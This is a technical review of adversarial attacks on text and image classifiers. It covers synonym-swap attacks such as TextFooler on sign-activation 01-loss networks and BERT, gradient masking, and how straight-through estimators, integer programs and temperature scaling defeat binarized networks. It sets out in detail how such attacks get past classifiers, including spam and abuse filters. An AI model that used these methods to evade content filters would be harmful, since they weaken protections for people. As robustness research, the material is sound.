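A is positive and B is negative. If the list of allowed substitutes for "beautifully" includes "terribly", robustness at A requires the classifier to label B positive, so a classifier that correctly labels B negative counts as fooled.

Suppose both sentences are in the test set. Robustness at B requires f(B) = negative, because every text belongs to its own substitution set. No classifier can meet both requirements, so if the attack tries the swap, after-attack accuracy on this pair cannot exceed 50%. Real test sets seldom contain such pairs, so a classifier can learn to ignore the difference between "beautifully" and "terribly" with almost no drop in the reported figures.

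Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an input like B, whose correct label has changed while the classifier's answer has not. They tested a model that classifies images of handwritten digits and had been proven to label at least 87% of test images correctly after any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered 50 images by hand within that limit so that they looked like different digits, and 40 people labelled them along with other images. For 88% of the altered images, at least 70% of the people who labelled them agreed on a new digit. The model's answers matched the human labels on only 12% of the 50. The proof was mathematically correct, but the changes it covered included some that should have altered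 the model's answer.

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found a similar trade-off in text. They trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using the method from *SAFER* to put randomly chosen synonyms in the training sentences. They then attacked the model with synonyms, trying to change its answer, and with antonyms. The antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. Training with synonyms cut the synonym attack's success rate from 36% to 11% but raised the antonym attack's from 56% to 63%.

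The absolute antonym figures are probably too high, since an opposite word does not always change the correct answer. The synonym lists may also have caused part of the increase. Chen and colleagues say they drew the lists from GloVe vectors, in which opposites can be close neighbours, so the training may have taught BERT to ignore some of the swaps that the antonym attack used. Some protection is possible without the trade-off, since training with A2T cut the synonym attack's success to 22% and left the antonym attack's almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to treat synonym versions as close to the original and antonym versions as far from it, cut the antonym attack's success to about 34%, but the synonym attack still succeeded about 26% of the time.

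### Why a similarity score cannot settle the matter

It would be convenient to have a measure of distance that put every text with the same label closer than any text with a different one. Write O(x) for the correct label of x. The measure would have to satisfy

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With the measure, you could keep one correctly labelled example of each class and give any new text the label of the nearest example. By the condition above, that label is always right, so the measure gives you a perfect classifier. A perfect yes-or-no filter for whether two texts deserve the same label would also give you one. Cosine thresholds can be useful, but a flawless one could replace the classifier being tested.

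*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses a stricter definition of "same meaning". It studies questions put to chatbots, and counts two questions as equivalent if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. Running that check at every step would take too much compute, so some of the paper's attacks search with cosine similarity and use the strict check only to decide which results count. The same procedure would suit classifiers, but the definition excludes too much. "Superb" implies "good" but not the reverse, so swapping one for the other fails the check, even though a review can be just as positive with either word. "An enjoyable thriller" would also fail as a rewriting of "the movie was good", because not every good film is a thriller.

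### Attackers who do not care about meaning

Some researchers think the focus on preserving meaning is misplaced. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security research should start from what real attackers want and test attacks on real security tasks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks researchers who study a set of rules for attackers in a security context to give at least one convincing example of where those rules would apply. It is hard to find one for the rule that attackers may only replace words with close synonyms, because a spammer, for example, has no original text to preserve and can write whatever gets past the filter.

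For spam, this argument is mostly right. The altered message must still be spam, because it has to make some readers buy or click, but it can be badly written and say something quite different from the first draft. Phishing is more demanding because the victim has to believe the message, and Dyrmishi and colleagues note that awkward vocabulary could give it away. They found that people suspected most altered texts, which is a problem for phishers but may hardly matter to spammers selling pills.

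Someone who alters an abusive post to get past a filter still needs its target to read it as abuse. Readers may forgive strange wording. Morris and colleagues give the similar example of people who download a pirated document and don't mind that somebody has altered it to evade a filter. But if the edits have removed the insult, the filter was right to let the post through.

If a program averages review scores and nobody reads the reviews, gibberish that the classifier labels "positive" is an effective attack. Gibberish has no correct sentiment, though, so making the classifier robust in the sense of f(x') = y does not help. Tramèr and colleagues allow for a "garbage" label in their definition, and a real scoring system would need some equivalent way to reject a text. Where people do read the reviews, or where the aim is to test whether a classifier can tell praise from criticism, the stricter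 view applies, and an altered review must still deserve its original label.

### What to put in the set, and what to keep out

Testing the fourth standard, correctness on every rewriting that keeps the meaning, therefore requires a substitution set designed for a particular task's labels. "Senate" can replace "Congress" when the task is sorting news by topic, but not when it is checking facts. The set should include rare synonyms, clumsy but understandable wording, and changes to sentence structure, because all of these can leave the right answer unchanged. It should exclude nonsense, texts that people would label differently from the original, and texts whose label they cannot agree on. A separate test should check whether the system rejects nonsense.

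A list of synonyms for single words does not guarantee that an altered text keeps its meaning, even if somebody has checked every entry. If each swap independently has a 99% chance of preserving the label, the chance after ten swaps is about 90%. At 95% per swap, it is about 60%. People need to judge whole altered texts, or the set of allowed changes has to limit how many words can change at once.

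People can't judge every text in a set of 10^31, but they can judge the ones that an attack finds. A workable test would let attacks search a broad set of rewritings, mix the texts that fool the classifier with unaltered ones, and ask several people to label them all without seeing the classifier's answers. An attack would count as successful only if a clear majority still chose the original label. The test should also include pairs like A and B, where a small edit does change the label, so that ignoring such edits doesn't improve a classifier's score. If no attack succeeded by this measure, that would be evidence that the classifier meets the fourth standard, but the evidence would be only as strong as the search and the range of rewritings it covered.

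## The sign-activation networks behind the "fool-proof" claim

The suggestion that text models could become "fool proof" rests on tests with one attack, TextFooler. Xue and Roshan ran it against small networks with sign activations, and it changed far fewer labels than it did in ordinary networks trained for the same tasks. This result is evidence for the weakest of the four standards, survival of one named attack. TextFooler changed the labels of about 6% of the correctly classified texts in one dataset and about 81% in another. Whether the result could lead to anything stronger depends on why the attack failed where it did.

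### What the networks compute

The main network in the paper starts from an average. It takes the GloVe vector of every word in the text, 200 numbers per word, and averages them into one list x of 200 numbers. This list goes into a hidden layer of 20 units. Each unit multiplies the 200 numbers by its own weights, adds up the results, adds a threshold and outputs only the sign of the total:

h_j = sign(W_j · x + b_j), for j = 1, ..., 20.

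A final unit does the same with the 20 outputs, and its sign is the label:

label = sign(w · h + w_0), where +1 might mean "positive" and −1 "negative".

The network has 4,041 parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. The hidden layer has 4,000 weights and 20 thresholds, and the final unit has 20 weights and one threshold.

Small changes to the text often have no effect on such a network. Replacing one word in a long review changes the average x only slightly. If none of the 20 totals crosses zero as a result, h stays the same, and so does the label. An ordinary sigmoid unit's output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it would change slightly after the same replacement.

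### A loss with no slope

Training looks for weights and thresholds that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (1 − sign(y_i (w · h(x_i) + w_0))),

where the sum runs over the n training texts and y_i is the correct label of text i, either +1 or −1. If the network gets text i right, y_i and the total have the same sign, and the text adds 0 to the sum. If it gets the text wrong, the text adds 2. Dividing by 2n turns the sum into the share of training texts that the network gets wrong, so 150 mistakes in 1,000 texts give a loss of 0.15. This is the 01 loss. The more usual cross-entropy loss also depends on how confident the network was in each answer.

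Engineers normally train networks by gradient descent, which works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight and then moves all the weights a little way downhill. The 01 loss gives this method nothing to follow. Take six training texts and a single unit that has already reduced each text to one total. The negative texts are at −2.0, −0.8 and 0.4, and the positive ones at −0.3, 0.9 and 1.7. The unit calls everything above a cut-off positive. Trying a cut-off halfway between each pair of neighbours gives these counts:

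| Cut-off | −1.4 | −0.55 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Moving the cut-off from −0.55 to −0.50 doesn't change the count, so the slope there is zero. The count changes only when the cut-off passes a text, and then it jumps. The sign units in the hidden layer cause the same difficulty one step earlier. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) point out in *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* that finding the weights with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard even for a single unit. This means no known method solves every such problem in reasonable time as the data grow.

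Binarized networks have a similar problem, because both their activations and their weights are limited to +1 and −1. Their designers usually train them with an approximate gradient, calculated as if the sign function had a slope. Xue and Roshan let the weights take any value and train without gradients.

### Searching one weight at a time

Their method is stochastic coordinate descent, which changes single weights by trial and error:

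1. Draw all the weights at random from a bell curve. Set each hidden unit's threshold at the median, so that half the training texts fall on either side, and set the final threshold wherever it gives the fewest mistakes.
2. Pick a random 75% of the training texts, sampled equally from the two classes.
3. Take the final unit and choose a random group of its weights. Add a fixed step to each weight, or subtract it, and after each change find the best threshold by trying the midpoints between neighbouring texts, as in the example above.
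4. Do the same for one hidden unit, chosen at random.
5. Count the mistakes on the full training set and accept the change if there are fewer than before. Then return to step 2.

The text experiments repeat this loop 1,000 times. In the earlier image version, Xue and colleagues used a step of 0.17, tried between 64 and 256 weights at a time, and kept the one change that removed the most mistakes.

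*Gradient free sign activation zero one loss neural networks for adversarially robust classification* (Xue, 2021), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Roshan, explains why the search takes little computation. When the cut-off moves from one midpoint to the next, it passes only one text, so the program can update the count of mistakes without classifying everything again. Xue adds that each round uses only part of the data because a smaller sample helps the search escape a local minimum, a setting that no single small change would improve. However, a sample that is too small represents the whole dataset badly. In Xue's tests, 75% was a good compromise.

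In the six-text example, cut-offs of −0.55 and 0.65 both give one mistake, so they have the same 01 loss. Two runs of the search could therefore end with different cut-offs, which would give different labels to every new text that falls between them. A network with 4,041 adjustable numbers can have far more ties of this kind.

Xue and Roshan therefore run the whole search eight times from different random starting points and combine the eight resulting networks by vote. In the 2020 image experiments, combining 32 two-layer 01-loss networks this way raised accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, from 34.3% to 46.4%. Doing the same with ordinary two-layer networks lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 47.4%. Voting helps most when the networks make different mistakes, so the large gain suggests that the 01-loss networks differed considerably from one another.

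### How they did against TextFooler

Xue and Roshan call the eight-network vote SCD01 and compare it with four alternatives. MLP also has 20 hidden units but uses sigmoid activations and logistic loss, the two-label form of cross-entropy. BNN is a binarized network trained with approximate gradients. RF is a random forest of eight decision trees, each of which sorts texts by a series of yes-or-no tests on single numbers. CNN is the WordCNN from the 2019 paper, with sigmoid activations, and is the only model that doesn't use averaged word vectors. The AG task here has only two topics, world news and sport.

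The table gives accuracy before and after the attack. The figure in brackets, which the paper doesn't report, is the attack success rate.

| Model | IMDB | Yelp | MR | AG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCD01 | 82 → 51% (38%) | 85 → 54% (36%) | 74 → 14% (81%) | 99 → 93% (6%) |
| BNN | 83.8 → 21.5% (74%) | 85 → 32.3% (62%) | 73.2 → 5.8% (92%) | 99.1 → 75.6% (24%) |
| MLP | 85 → 0% (100%) | 87.3 → 0.2% (~100%) | 75 → 2.3% (97%) | 99 → 51.4% (48%) |
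| RF | 76.7 → 11% (86%) | 77.7 → 7.5% (90%) | 68.1 → 2.1% (97%) | 96.7 → 72.2% (25%) |
| CNN | 89.2 → 0% (100%) | 94 → 1.1% (99%) | 78 → 2.8% (96%) | 96.5 → 49.1% (49%) |

SCD01 came first on all four datasets, by a wide margin on three of them. Attacking it also took the most queries, an average of 3,279 per IMDB review compared with 686 for MLP. Xue and Roshan point out that a system that limits queries would look even better.

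On the short MR sentences, however, TextFooler still defeated SCD01 four times out of five. The 51% on IMDB is well above MLP's zero, but barely above the 50% that guessing would score on a balanced two-label set. The AG result is the best, but separating sport from world news is easy, and even the ordinary networks kept about half their accuracy on it. The paper doesn't report how many texts it attacked or how much the figures vary when the training is repeated, so small differences between cells may not mean much.

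The CNN row's figures for IMDB, Yelp and MR match those for WordCNN in the 2019 TextFooler paper, apart from rounding, so Xue and Roshan may have copied them. If so, the figures are for single networks, although the caption describes every model as a vote of eight.

SCD01's resistance came with lower accuracy on unaltered text, mostly because of the averaging. Compared with MLP, which starts from the same averaged vectors, SCD01 is 3 percentage points less accurate on IMDB, about 2 on Yelp and 1 on MR, and equally accurate on AG. Compared with WordCNN, which reads the words in order, it is about 7 points less accurate on IMDB, 9 on Yelp and 4 on MR. Compared with BERT's 2019 results, it makes about twice as many mistakes on unaltered IMDB reviews (18% against 9%) and five times as many on Yelp (15% against 3%).

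### The version that counts matches

Xue and Roshan also built convolutional networks with sign activations. Each filter outputs +1 for every short run of words that matches its pattern and −1 for every run that doesn't. Pooling then combines the filter's outputs into one number for the whole text. CNN01 pools in the ordinary way, by averaging the outputs, while CNN01-FS adds up only the +1s, which counts the matches.

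Their reason for counting is that an average depends on length. Four keywords make up 40% of a ten-word sentence but only 4% of a hundred-word one, whereas the count is four in both. They made the same change to the sigmoid network, producing CNN-FS, so the results form a neat two-by-two experiment:

| Model | IMDB | Yelp | MR | AG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (sigmoid, average) | 86.9 → 0.3% (~100%) | 92.2 → 10.7% (88%) | 79.4 → 9.2% (88%) | 86.9 → 3.3% (96%) |
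| CNN-FS (sigmoid, sum) | 88.4 → 8.5% (90%) | 92.9 → 3% (97%) | 79.1 → 14.9% (81%) | 85.8 → 4.3% (95%) |
| CNN01 (sign, average) | 84.9 → 0.2% (~100%) | 89.4 → 19.5% (78%) | 77.6 → 13.1% (83%) | 85.7 → 5.7% (93%) |
| CNN01-FS (sign, sum) | 80.7 → 67.9% (16%) | 89.6 → 64.6% (28%) | 76.6 → 40.9% (47%) | 84.3 → 66.7% (21%) |

CNN01, in the third row, has sign activations and eight votes, yet its accuracy on IMDB fell to 0.2%, slightly below that of the sigmoid network. Sign activations alone therefore cannot explain the gain, and neither can the summing alone, since CNN-FS also did badly. Only the combination worked, and Xue and Roshan describe TextFooler as "practically useless" against CNN01-FS. That is fair for IMDB, but on MR the attack still succeeded on nearly half of the correctly labelled sentences.

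The argument about length doesn't explain why the combination matters. It applies just as much to the sigmoid network, where summing raised after-attack accuracy by 8 points on IMDB and lowered it by almost 8 on Yelp. Length also stays fixed while TextFooler works on a text, because the attack swaps words one for one. If a filter matches c of a text's L word windows, the ordinary average is

(c − (L − c)) / L = 2c/L − 1,

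so for any one text the average and the count carry the same information. The benefit must come from how training sets the later weights and thresholds when it sees counts from texts of many lengths. Perhaps a long review with many matches ends up so far from the dividing line that no single swap brings it noticeably closer. The paper doesn't examine this.

The paper doesn't describe how CNN01 was trained either. Xue's dissertation describes an image classifier of the same name. Its first layer has sign activations and is trained by coordinate descent, while the layers above it are trained by gradient descent. The first layer is then frozen, the second is switched to sign activations, and the process repeats for later layers. Xue combined the two methods because coordinate descent alone tended to get stuck in deeper networks. Even so, training on CIFAR10 took about 19 times as long as for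 an ordinary network. The last hidden layer keeps an ordinary activation because changing it to sign lowered accuracy sharply. If the text version follows the same design, it too is only partly a sign network.

Counting matches also lowers accuracy on unaltered text. CNN01-FS scores about 6 points below the sigmoid CNN on IMDB reviews and 2 to 3 points below it on the other three collections.

The two tables are hard to compare. When TextFooler fails on a text, it has to try every candidate for every word, and the number of candidates depends mainly on the text. A classifier that resists more often should therefore require more queries. CNN01-FS resisted more often than SCD01 on IMDB, but the attack used only 1,288 queries per review on it, compared with 3,279 on SCD01. Yelp shows the same pattern, with 566 against 1,908. Some setting probably differed between the two experiments. The convolutional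 program may have cut long reviews short, which would have left the attacker fewer words to replace. On the short MR sentences, CNN01-FS required more queries than SCD01 (265 against 186). Clean accuracy on AG also differs between the tables, without explanation, at 96.5% to 99.1% in the first and 84.3% to 86.9% in the second.

### What TextFooler sees in a vote of eight

Xue and Roshan suggest that their networks resist TextFooler partly because the attack relies on output probabilities. A sign network does not output probabilities, so they use each label's share of the votes as its probability. They write that these probabilities "are not useful enough for TextFooler to volley an effective attack".

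With eight voters, the score for a label can take only nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8. If deleting a word doesn't change any network's vote, TextFooler gives that word an importance of exactly zero. In a long review this may happen for almost every word, and then the order in which the attack tries them is arbitrary. This could weaken the attack, because in the 2019 experiments replacing words at random positions did far less damage than the full attack.

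The rule for accepting swaps causes a second problem for the attacker. Suppose, to simplify, that each of the eight networks decides by a single total, that all eight totals are at +10, and that four synonyms are available, each of which would lower every total by 3. Against one ordinary network with a smooth score, TextFooler keeps the first swap because it lowers the score. After the fourth swap, the total is −2 and the label has changed. Against the vote, the first swap lowers all the totals to +7, but every network still votes "positive". The score hasn't fallen, so the attack discards the swap and tries the next word, starting from +10. It stops after four failures, even though the text with all four swaps would have fooled all eight networks.

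That would be gradient masking. The explanation also fits the results by text length. A swap moves the average ten times as far in a 20-word sentence as in a 200-word review, so it is more likely to change a vote and give the attack a signal to follow. SCD01 did worst on MR, where sentences average 20 words. But short texts are easier to push across a decision boundary anyway, so other explanations would fit this pattern too.

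Other results in the paper suggest that coarse scores are only part of the explanation. A forest of eight trees also has nine possible scores if it reports the share of trees that voted for each label, yet its accuracy on IMDB fell from 76.7% to 11%. CNN01 is stronger evidence because Xue and Roshan say they obtained their models' probabilities by counting votes. TextFooler needed 299 queries per review to reduce CNN01's accuracy on IMDB to 0.2%, almost the same as the 301 it needed for the sigmoid CNN. Nine levels were evidently enough to guide an attack on CNN01, presumably because swapping a single word often changed votes.

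The MLP in the first table is also a vote of eight networks, but the paper doesn't say whether TextFooler received its vote counts or its averaged probabilities. If it received probabilities, SCD01 had an advantage unrelated to sign activations or the 01 loss. The paper lacks an obvious control, which is to give the MLP the same advantage by reporting only how many of its eight networks voted for each label.

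### Networks that fail on different inputs

Combining the votes of eight networks might also make the classifier harder to fool. If the networks learned different boundaries, a swap that fools one may not fool the other seven. Suppose a swap has a 20% chance of fooling any given network. It would defeat the vote 20% of the time if all eight always failed together, but if they failed independently, the chance of fooling at least five would be only about 1%.

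Xue's dissertation measured this kind of disagreement on images. Xue trained eight networks of the same design from different random starts, attacked one with white-box access, and then tested the other seven on the altered images. In one test, the networks had to tell birds from deer. Each 01-loss network classified at most 0.4% of the images correctly when the attack was aimed at it, but between 53% and 71% when the attack was aimed at one of the others. The attacks on other networks did little harm, since the task was hard and the eight networks voting together got only about 67% of the unaltered images right. Ordinary networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones alone, scored between 0.05% and 6% on images made to fool another network of the same design.

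The dissertation reports the same measurement for two further designs, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the training method from that of the activations. These are average accuracies on images made to fool a sibling:

| Activation and loss | Training method | Birds or deer | Frogs or ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, 01 loss | Coordinate descent | 61.3% | 88.4% |
| ReLU, cross-entropy | Coordinate descent | 40.7% | 82.7% |
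| Sign, cross-entropy | Approximate gradients | 0.4% | 9.6% |
| ReLU, cross-entropy | Gradient descent | 1.6% | 10.7% |

Most of the disagreement seems to come from coordinate descent. When Xue used this random search to train networks with ordinary activations and an ordinary loss, they also resisted adversarial images made for other networks of the same kind, while sign networks trained with approximate gradients did not. The 01 loss added to this effect, especially for birds and deer. In 2020, Xue and colleagues had attributed the disagreement to the many different solutions that have the same 01 loss, and the ties in the six-text example show how this can happen. But the second row of the table suggests that a search that depends heavily on its random starting point and choices can also produce varied networks under another loss.

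Disagreement between members doesn't protect them from an attacker who can target the whole group. In *Accuracy of White Box and Black Box Adversarial Attacks* (2023), also by Xue and Roshan, a white-box attack reduced the accuracy of the vote of ReLU networks trained by coordinate descent to nearly 0%, while the 01-loss vote kept 31%.

Disagreement also doesn't fully explain why TextFooler failed. If one swap changes the first network's vote and another changes the second's, the attack sees the score drop from 8/8 to 7/8 and then to 6/8. It keeps both swaps and can go on to defeat the networks one by one. Disagreement slows this process, and a later swap may undo an earlier vote change, but the score still guides the attack whenever a vote changes. Disagreement and coarse scores probably both contributed to SCD01's results, with coarse scores mattering more in long reviews, where a single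 swap rarely changes a vote.

Changing the number of networks would help show whether coarse scores or disagreement between networks protects SCD01, because the two explanations imply opposite results. With a single network, the score can only be 0 or 1, so TextFooler gets no guidance before the label changes. If coarse scores protect SCD01, one network should resist attack at least as well as eight, and a hundred networks, with 101 possible scores, should do worse. If disagreement protects it, a hundred should do better than eight, and one should do worst. Xue and Roshan report results only for eight. Another test would be to give TextFooler the average of the totals inside the final units, before the networks reduce them to votes. That would provide a finer score without changing the classifier's answers.

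### What nobody has tried on the text models

TextFooler is the only attack in the 2024 paper. Xue and Roshan didn't try a label-only attack, which doesn't use the vote counts and so couldn't be misled by them. They also didn't try a white-box attack on the text models, although an attacker who knew the weights could calculate how far each of the 20 hidden totals was from zero and choose swaps that moved several at once. And they didn't try a substitute-model attack, in which the attacker collects labels from the target, trains a similar model on them and attacks the target with altered texts that fool the copy. The group had tried all three kinds of attack on its image classifiers, with mixed results.

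The researchers also didn't ask people whether the altered texts kept their meaning. Some of TextFooler's successes against SCD01 may therefore have been bad swaps that changed the correct label, which would make the networks look weaker than they are. But nobody tested whether the networks had become less sensitive to changes that should alter the label. CNN01-FS might also be vulnerable to added text, which these attacks didn't test because TextFooler never adds words. Added text can create matches but not remove them, so an attacker who was free to pad a review with suitable phrases could raise the counts.

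The abstract offers a different kind of evidence for robustness, a public challenge to attack the group's CIFAR10 models that reportedly "remains undefeated". The challenge was still on Roshan's university homepage in June 2026. It is open to white-box attacks on sign-activation 01-loss networks that tell two kinds of CIFAR10 object apart. An attack may change each colour value in an image by at most 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The 2024 paper doesn't report how many people have tried or define what counts as a defeat. Success must require more than getting some images misclassified within the limit, because Xue had already done that in 2021. In the dissertation, a white-box attack with the same limit cut the accuracy of a 01-loss vote on aeroplanes and cars from 85.4% to 26.9%.

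The challenge covers only images, so even a long run without a winner would provide little evidence about synonym swaps. The text models have no comparable record. Xue and Roshan made their code freely available in 2024, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a replication of their text results or a further attack on those networks.

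## Sign-activation and binarized networks under attacks built for them

No one has published a white-box attack on Xue and Roshan's text models, so the closest evidence comes from image classifiers. Researchers have attacked two kinds of sign network that classify images, the 01-loss network from Xue and Roshan's group at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) and the binarized network, which more people have studied because it saves memory and power on small devices. Images are easier to attack than text, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly instead of having to swap whole words.

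### Following a slope that isn't there

Most white-box attacks on images use gradients. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It works out for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the classifier's loss, then moves every pixel by the full allowed amount in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

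new x = clip(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x)).

Here α is the step size, and "clip" pulls back any pixel that has moved further than the limit from its original value.

A sign unit gives these attacks no useful slope to follow. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs and outputs the sign of the total a = 2x₁ − x₂. If x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5, then a = 0.3 and the unit outputs +1. Raising x₁ to 0.41 raises the total to 0.32, but the output stays at +1, so the slope is zero. The slope is zero everywhere except at a = 0, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined.

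Attackers get around this with the straight-through estimator, which engineers already used to train binarized networks. On the forward pass, the network uses its real sign units. The backward pass, which calculates the gradient, treats each sign unit as if it had a slope of 1 when its total is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives slopes of 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so an attacker trying to flip the output should lower x₁ and raise x₂. Moving each by 0.15 gives 2 × 0.25 − 0.65 = −0.15, and the unit outputs −1.

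The estimate can also fail. If the total had been 3, the pretended slope would have been zero and the attack would have stalled. A wider window would have fixed that. In a network with several layers, errors in the pretended slopes can add up, so the attacker changes the input in the wrong direction.

Accuracy that stays high only because an attack has stalled is a case of gradient masking. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, build on a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which found that several defences had seemed secure only because they broke gradient descent, sometimes unintentionally. The cause can be a component with no usable gradient, randomness that changes the gradient at every query, or gradients that vanish or explode during backpropagation. Two warning signs are that extra steps don't help the attack and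 that an attacker who never uses the target's gradients does better than one who does.

### Binarized networks that looked robust

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, found the second warning sign in their own results, though they still thought that binarization offered some real protection. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tried a binarized network with a small learned multiplier in its hidden layers, which keeps the numbers inside the network from growing too large. The substitute-model attack uses FGSM on a copy of the target. These are the accuracies for the largest networks:

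| Attack | Ordinary network | Binarized | Binarized with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 17% | 78% | 16% |
| FGSM on a substitute model | 73% | 39% | 54% |

An attacker who can see the whole model should do at least as well as one who practises on a copy. Against the plain binarized network, the attacker with the copy did far better, so much of the 78% must come from the white-box attack failing. The result with the multiplier supports this, since the network was still binarized but its accuracy under the white-box attack fell to the level of the ordinary network.

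Binarization helped more against Carlini and Wagner's slower attack, which improves each altered image over many rounds. After 100 rounds, almost all the ordinary networks had zero accuracy, while the largest binarized network still had 22%, and 19% after 1,000 rounds. Galloway and colleagues got their best result, 71% after 100 rounds, from a small network that redraws the weights of one layer at random for every query, but its accuracy fell to 38% after 1,000 rounds. In *ARBiBench*, a later comparison of binarized networks, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say other researchers have since shown that this kind of random defence gives only fake robustness.

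### Searching without gradients

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided the problem of gradients by writing the attack as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Their program has one unknown for the change to each pixel, which must stay within the limit. It also has a yes-or-no unknown for each hidden unit, which records whether the unit's total is positive. Constraints link these unknowns so that they describe what the network would compute. The solver then looks for the pixel changes that most increase the score of a chosen wrong label relative to the label the network originally gave.

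If the solver finishes, it has found the best possible attack, so the result doesn't depend on how well a smooth approximation fits. But the solver can be slow. When each pixel could change by at most 0.01, it took 27 seconds on average for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and 777 seconds when each layer had 200. With larger limits, most runs hit the half-hour cut-off.

Khalil and colleagues therefore built a faster method, IProp, that splits the problem up by layer. It sets target outputs for the last hidden layer, finds the outputs of the layer before that would produce as many of them as possible, and continues back to the pixels. It targets only a few new units at a time, because a target that looks easy in the last layer may be impossible to reach with small changes to the image. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, IProp caused more wrong predictions than repeated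 FGSM with a smooth approximation for nearly all the network sizes and limits they tried. They also plotted the outputs of a small binarized network and its smooth approximation as one input varied, and the two curves looked very different.

### Rescaling the scores

Gupta and Ajanthan showed that gradient attacks could do much better than this comparison suggested. They tested the standard VGG-16 and ResNet-18 designs on CIFAR10 photographs, letting PGD change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Binarized networks kept far more accuracy than ordinary ones, but there were signs of masking. Giving the attack more steps didn't help it, and images made to fool an ordinary network did more damage than a direct white-box attack. Increasing the allowed change showed no sign of masking, so a defender who ran only that check would have missed it.

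They traced the failure to the last stage of the network, where a function called softmax turns the scores for the labels into probabilities. With two labels, the probability p of the correct one depends only on the gap between the two scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

The attacker's gradient is proportional to 1 − p. Binarized networks tend to produce large scores, so suppose the gap between the two scores is 30. Then 1 − p is about 10⁻¹³, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero, which gives PGD no direction to move in. If the attacker first multiplies both scores by 0.1, the gap becomes 3, p becomes 0.953 and the gradient is no longer zero. This scaling doesn't change the label because it keeps the scores in the same order.

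This is called temperature scaling. The multiplier must not be too small either, because it also shrinks the gradient directly. Gupta and Ajanthan give two ways of choosing it from the network's own derivatives, and both worked almost perfectly. The table gives the accuracies with one of them:

| CIFAR10 network | No attack | PGD | PGD with 20 random starts | PGD with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
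| VGG-16, ordinary | 93.3% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, binarized | 89.7% | 78.0% | 59.3% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-18, binarized | 87.7% | 8.6% | 1.9% | 0.03% |

Judging by the second column of figures alone, a binarized VGG-16 appears to resist a strong white-box attack almost four times out of five. Most of this false robustness remained even when the attack used 20 random starts, which required much more computation. On a small MNIST network with five hidden layers, the rescaled attack also flipped more predictions than IProp at every limit tested.

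Rescaling doesn't defeat every network. Some had been adversarially trained on altered images, and the new attack lowered the accuracy of one of these, a binarized ResNet-18, only from 41.3% to 40.8%. That network's robustness came from its training, and an ordinary network trained the same way did somewhat better, at 47.2%. Rescaling also can't help where the network's own derivative is zero, so an attacker facing pure sign units still needs the straight-through estimator or something similar.

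### The same network at 3% and at 82%

Zhao and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-18 and seven binarized versions of it with ten attacks. They report how much of its original accuracy each network kept, so that networks with different clean accuracies are comparable. These are some of the CIFAR10 results, with a limit of 0.03 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Ordinary | Seven binarized versions |
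|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | The whole model | 7.9% | 0–4.6% |
| NATTACK | Scores | 7.1% | 1.3–15.9% |
| Square | Scores | 18.2% | 17.5–28.4% |
| Boundary | Labels only | 63.7% | 68.1–74.8% |
| Evolutionary | Labels only | 37.8% | 78.5–81.7% |

The binarized version that kept 81.7% accuracy under the Evolutionary attack kept only 2.8% under PGD with the same perturbation limit. Nearly every image therefore had a misclassified neighbour within that limit, but the Evolutionary attack, which sees only labels, failed to find most of them in 10,000 queries. Testing with that attack alone would suggest that binarization more than doubles robustness. The attack's failure has some practical value for someone defending a service that shows only labels and limits queries, but it doesn't make the network robust in the sense of f(x') = y for every allowed x'.

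The white-box ranking also depends on the data, so the CIFAR10 results don't show that binarization always makes networks weaker. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Zhao and colleagues found that the binarized networks resisted white-box attacks better than the ordinary one.

### The 01-loss networks

The NJIT group found early on that the lack of a gradient does not by itself protect a network from attack. In *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks*, Xue and Roshan (2018) built a sign network with random filters and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. They attacked it through a substitute model, using photographs from STL10, which has ten categories and larger images than CIFAR10. The sign network labelled 51% of the altered images correctly, while three ordinary trained networks, each attacked through its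 own substitute, scored between 46% and 58%. They concluded that their model failed like the others "despite the sign activation function and lack of gradient".

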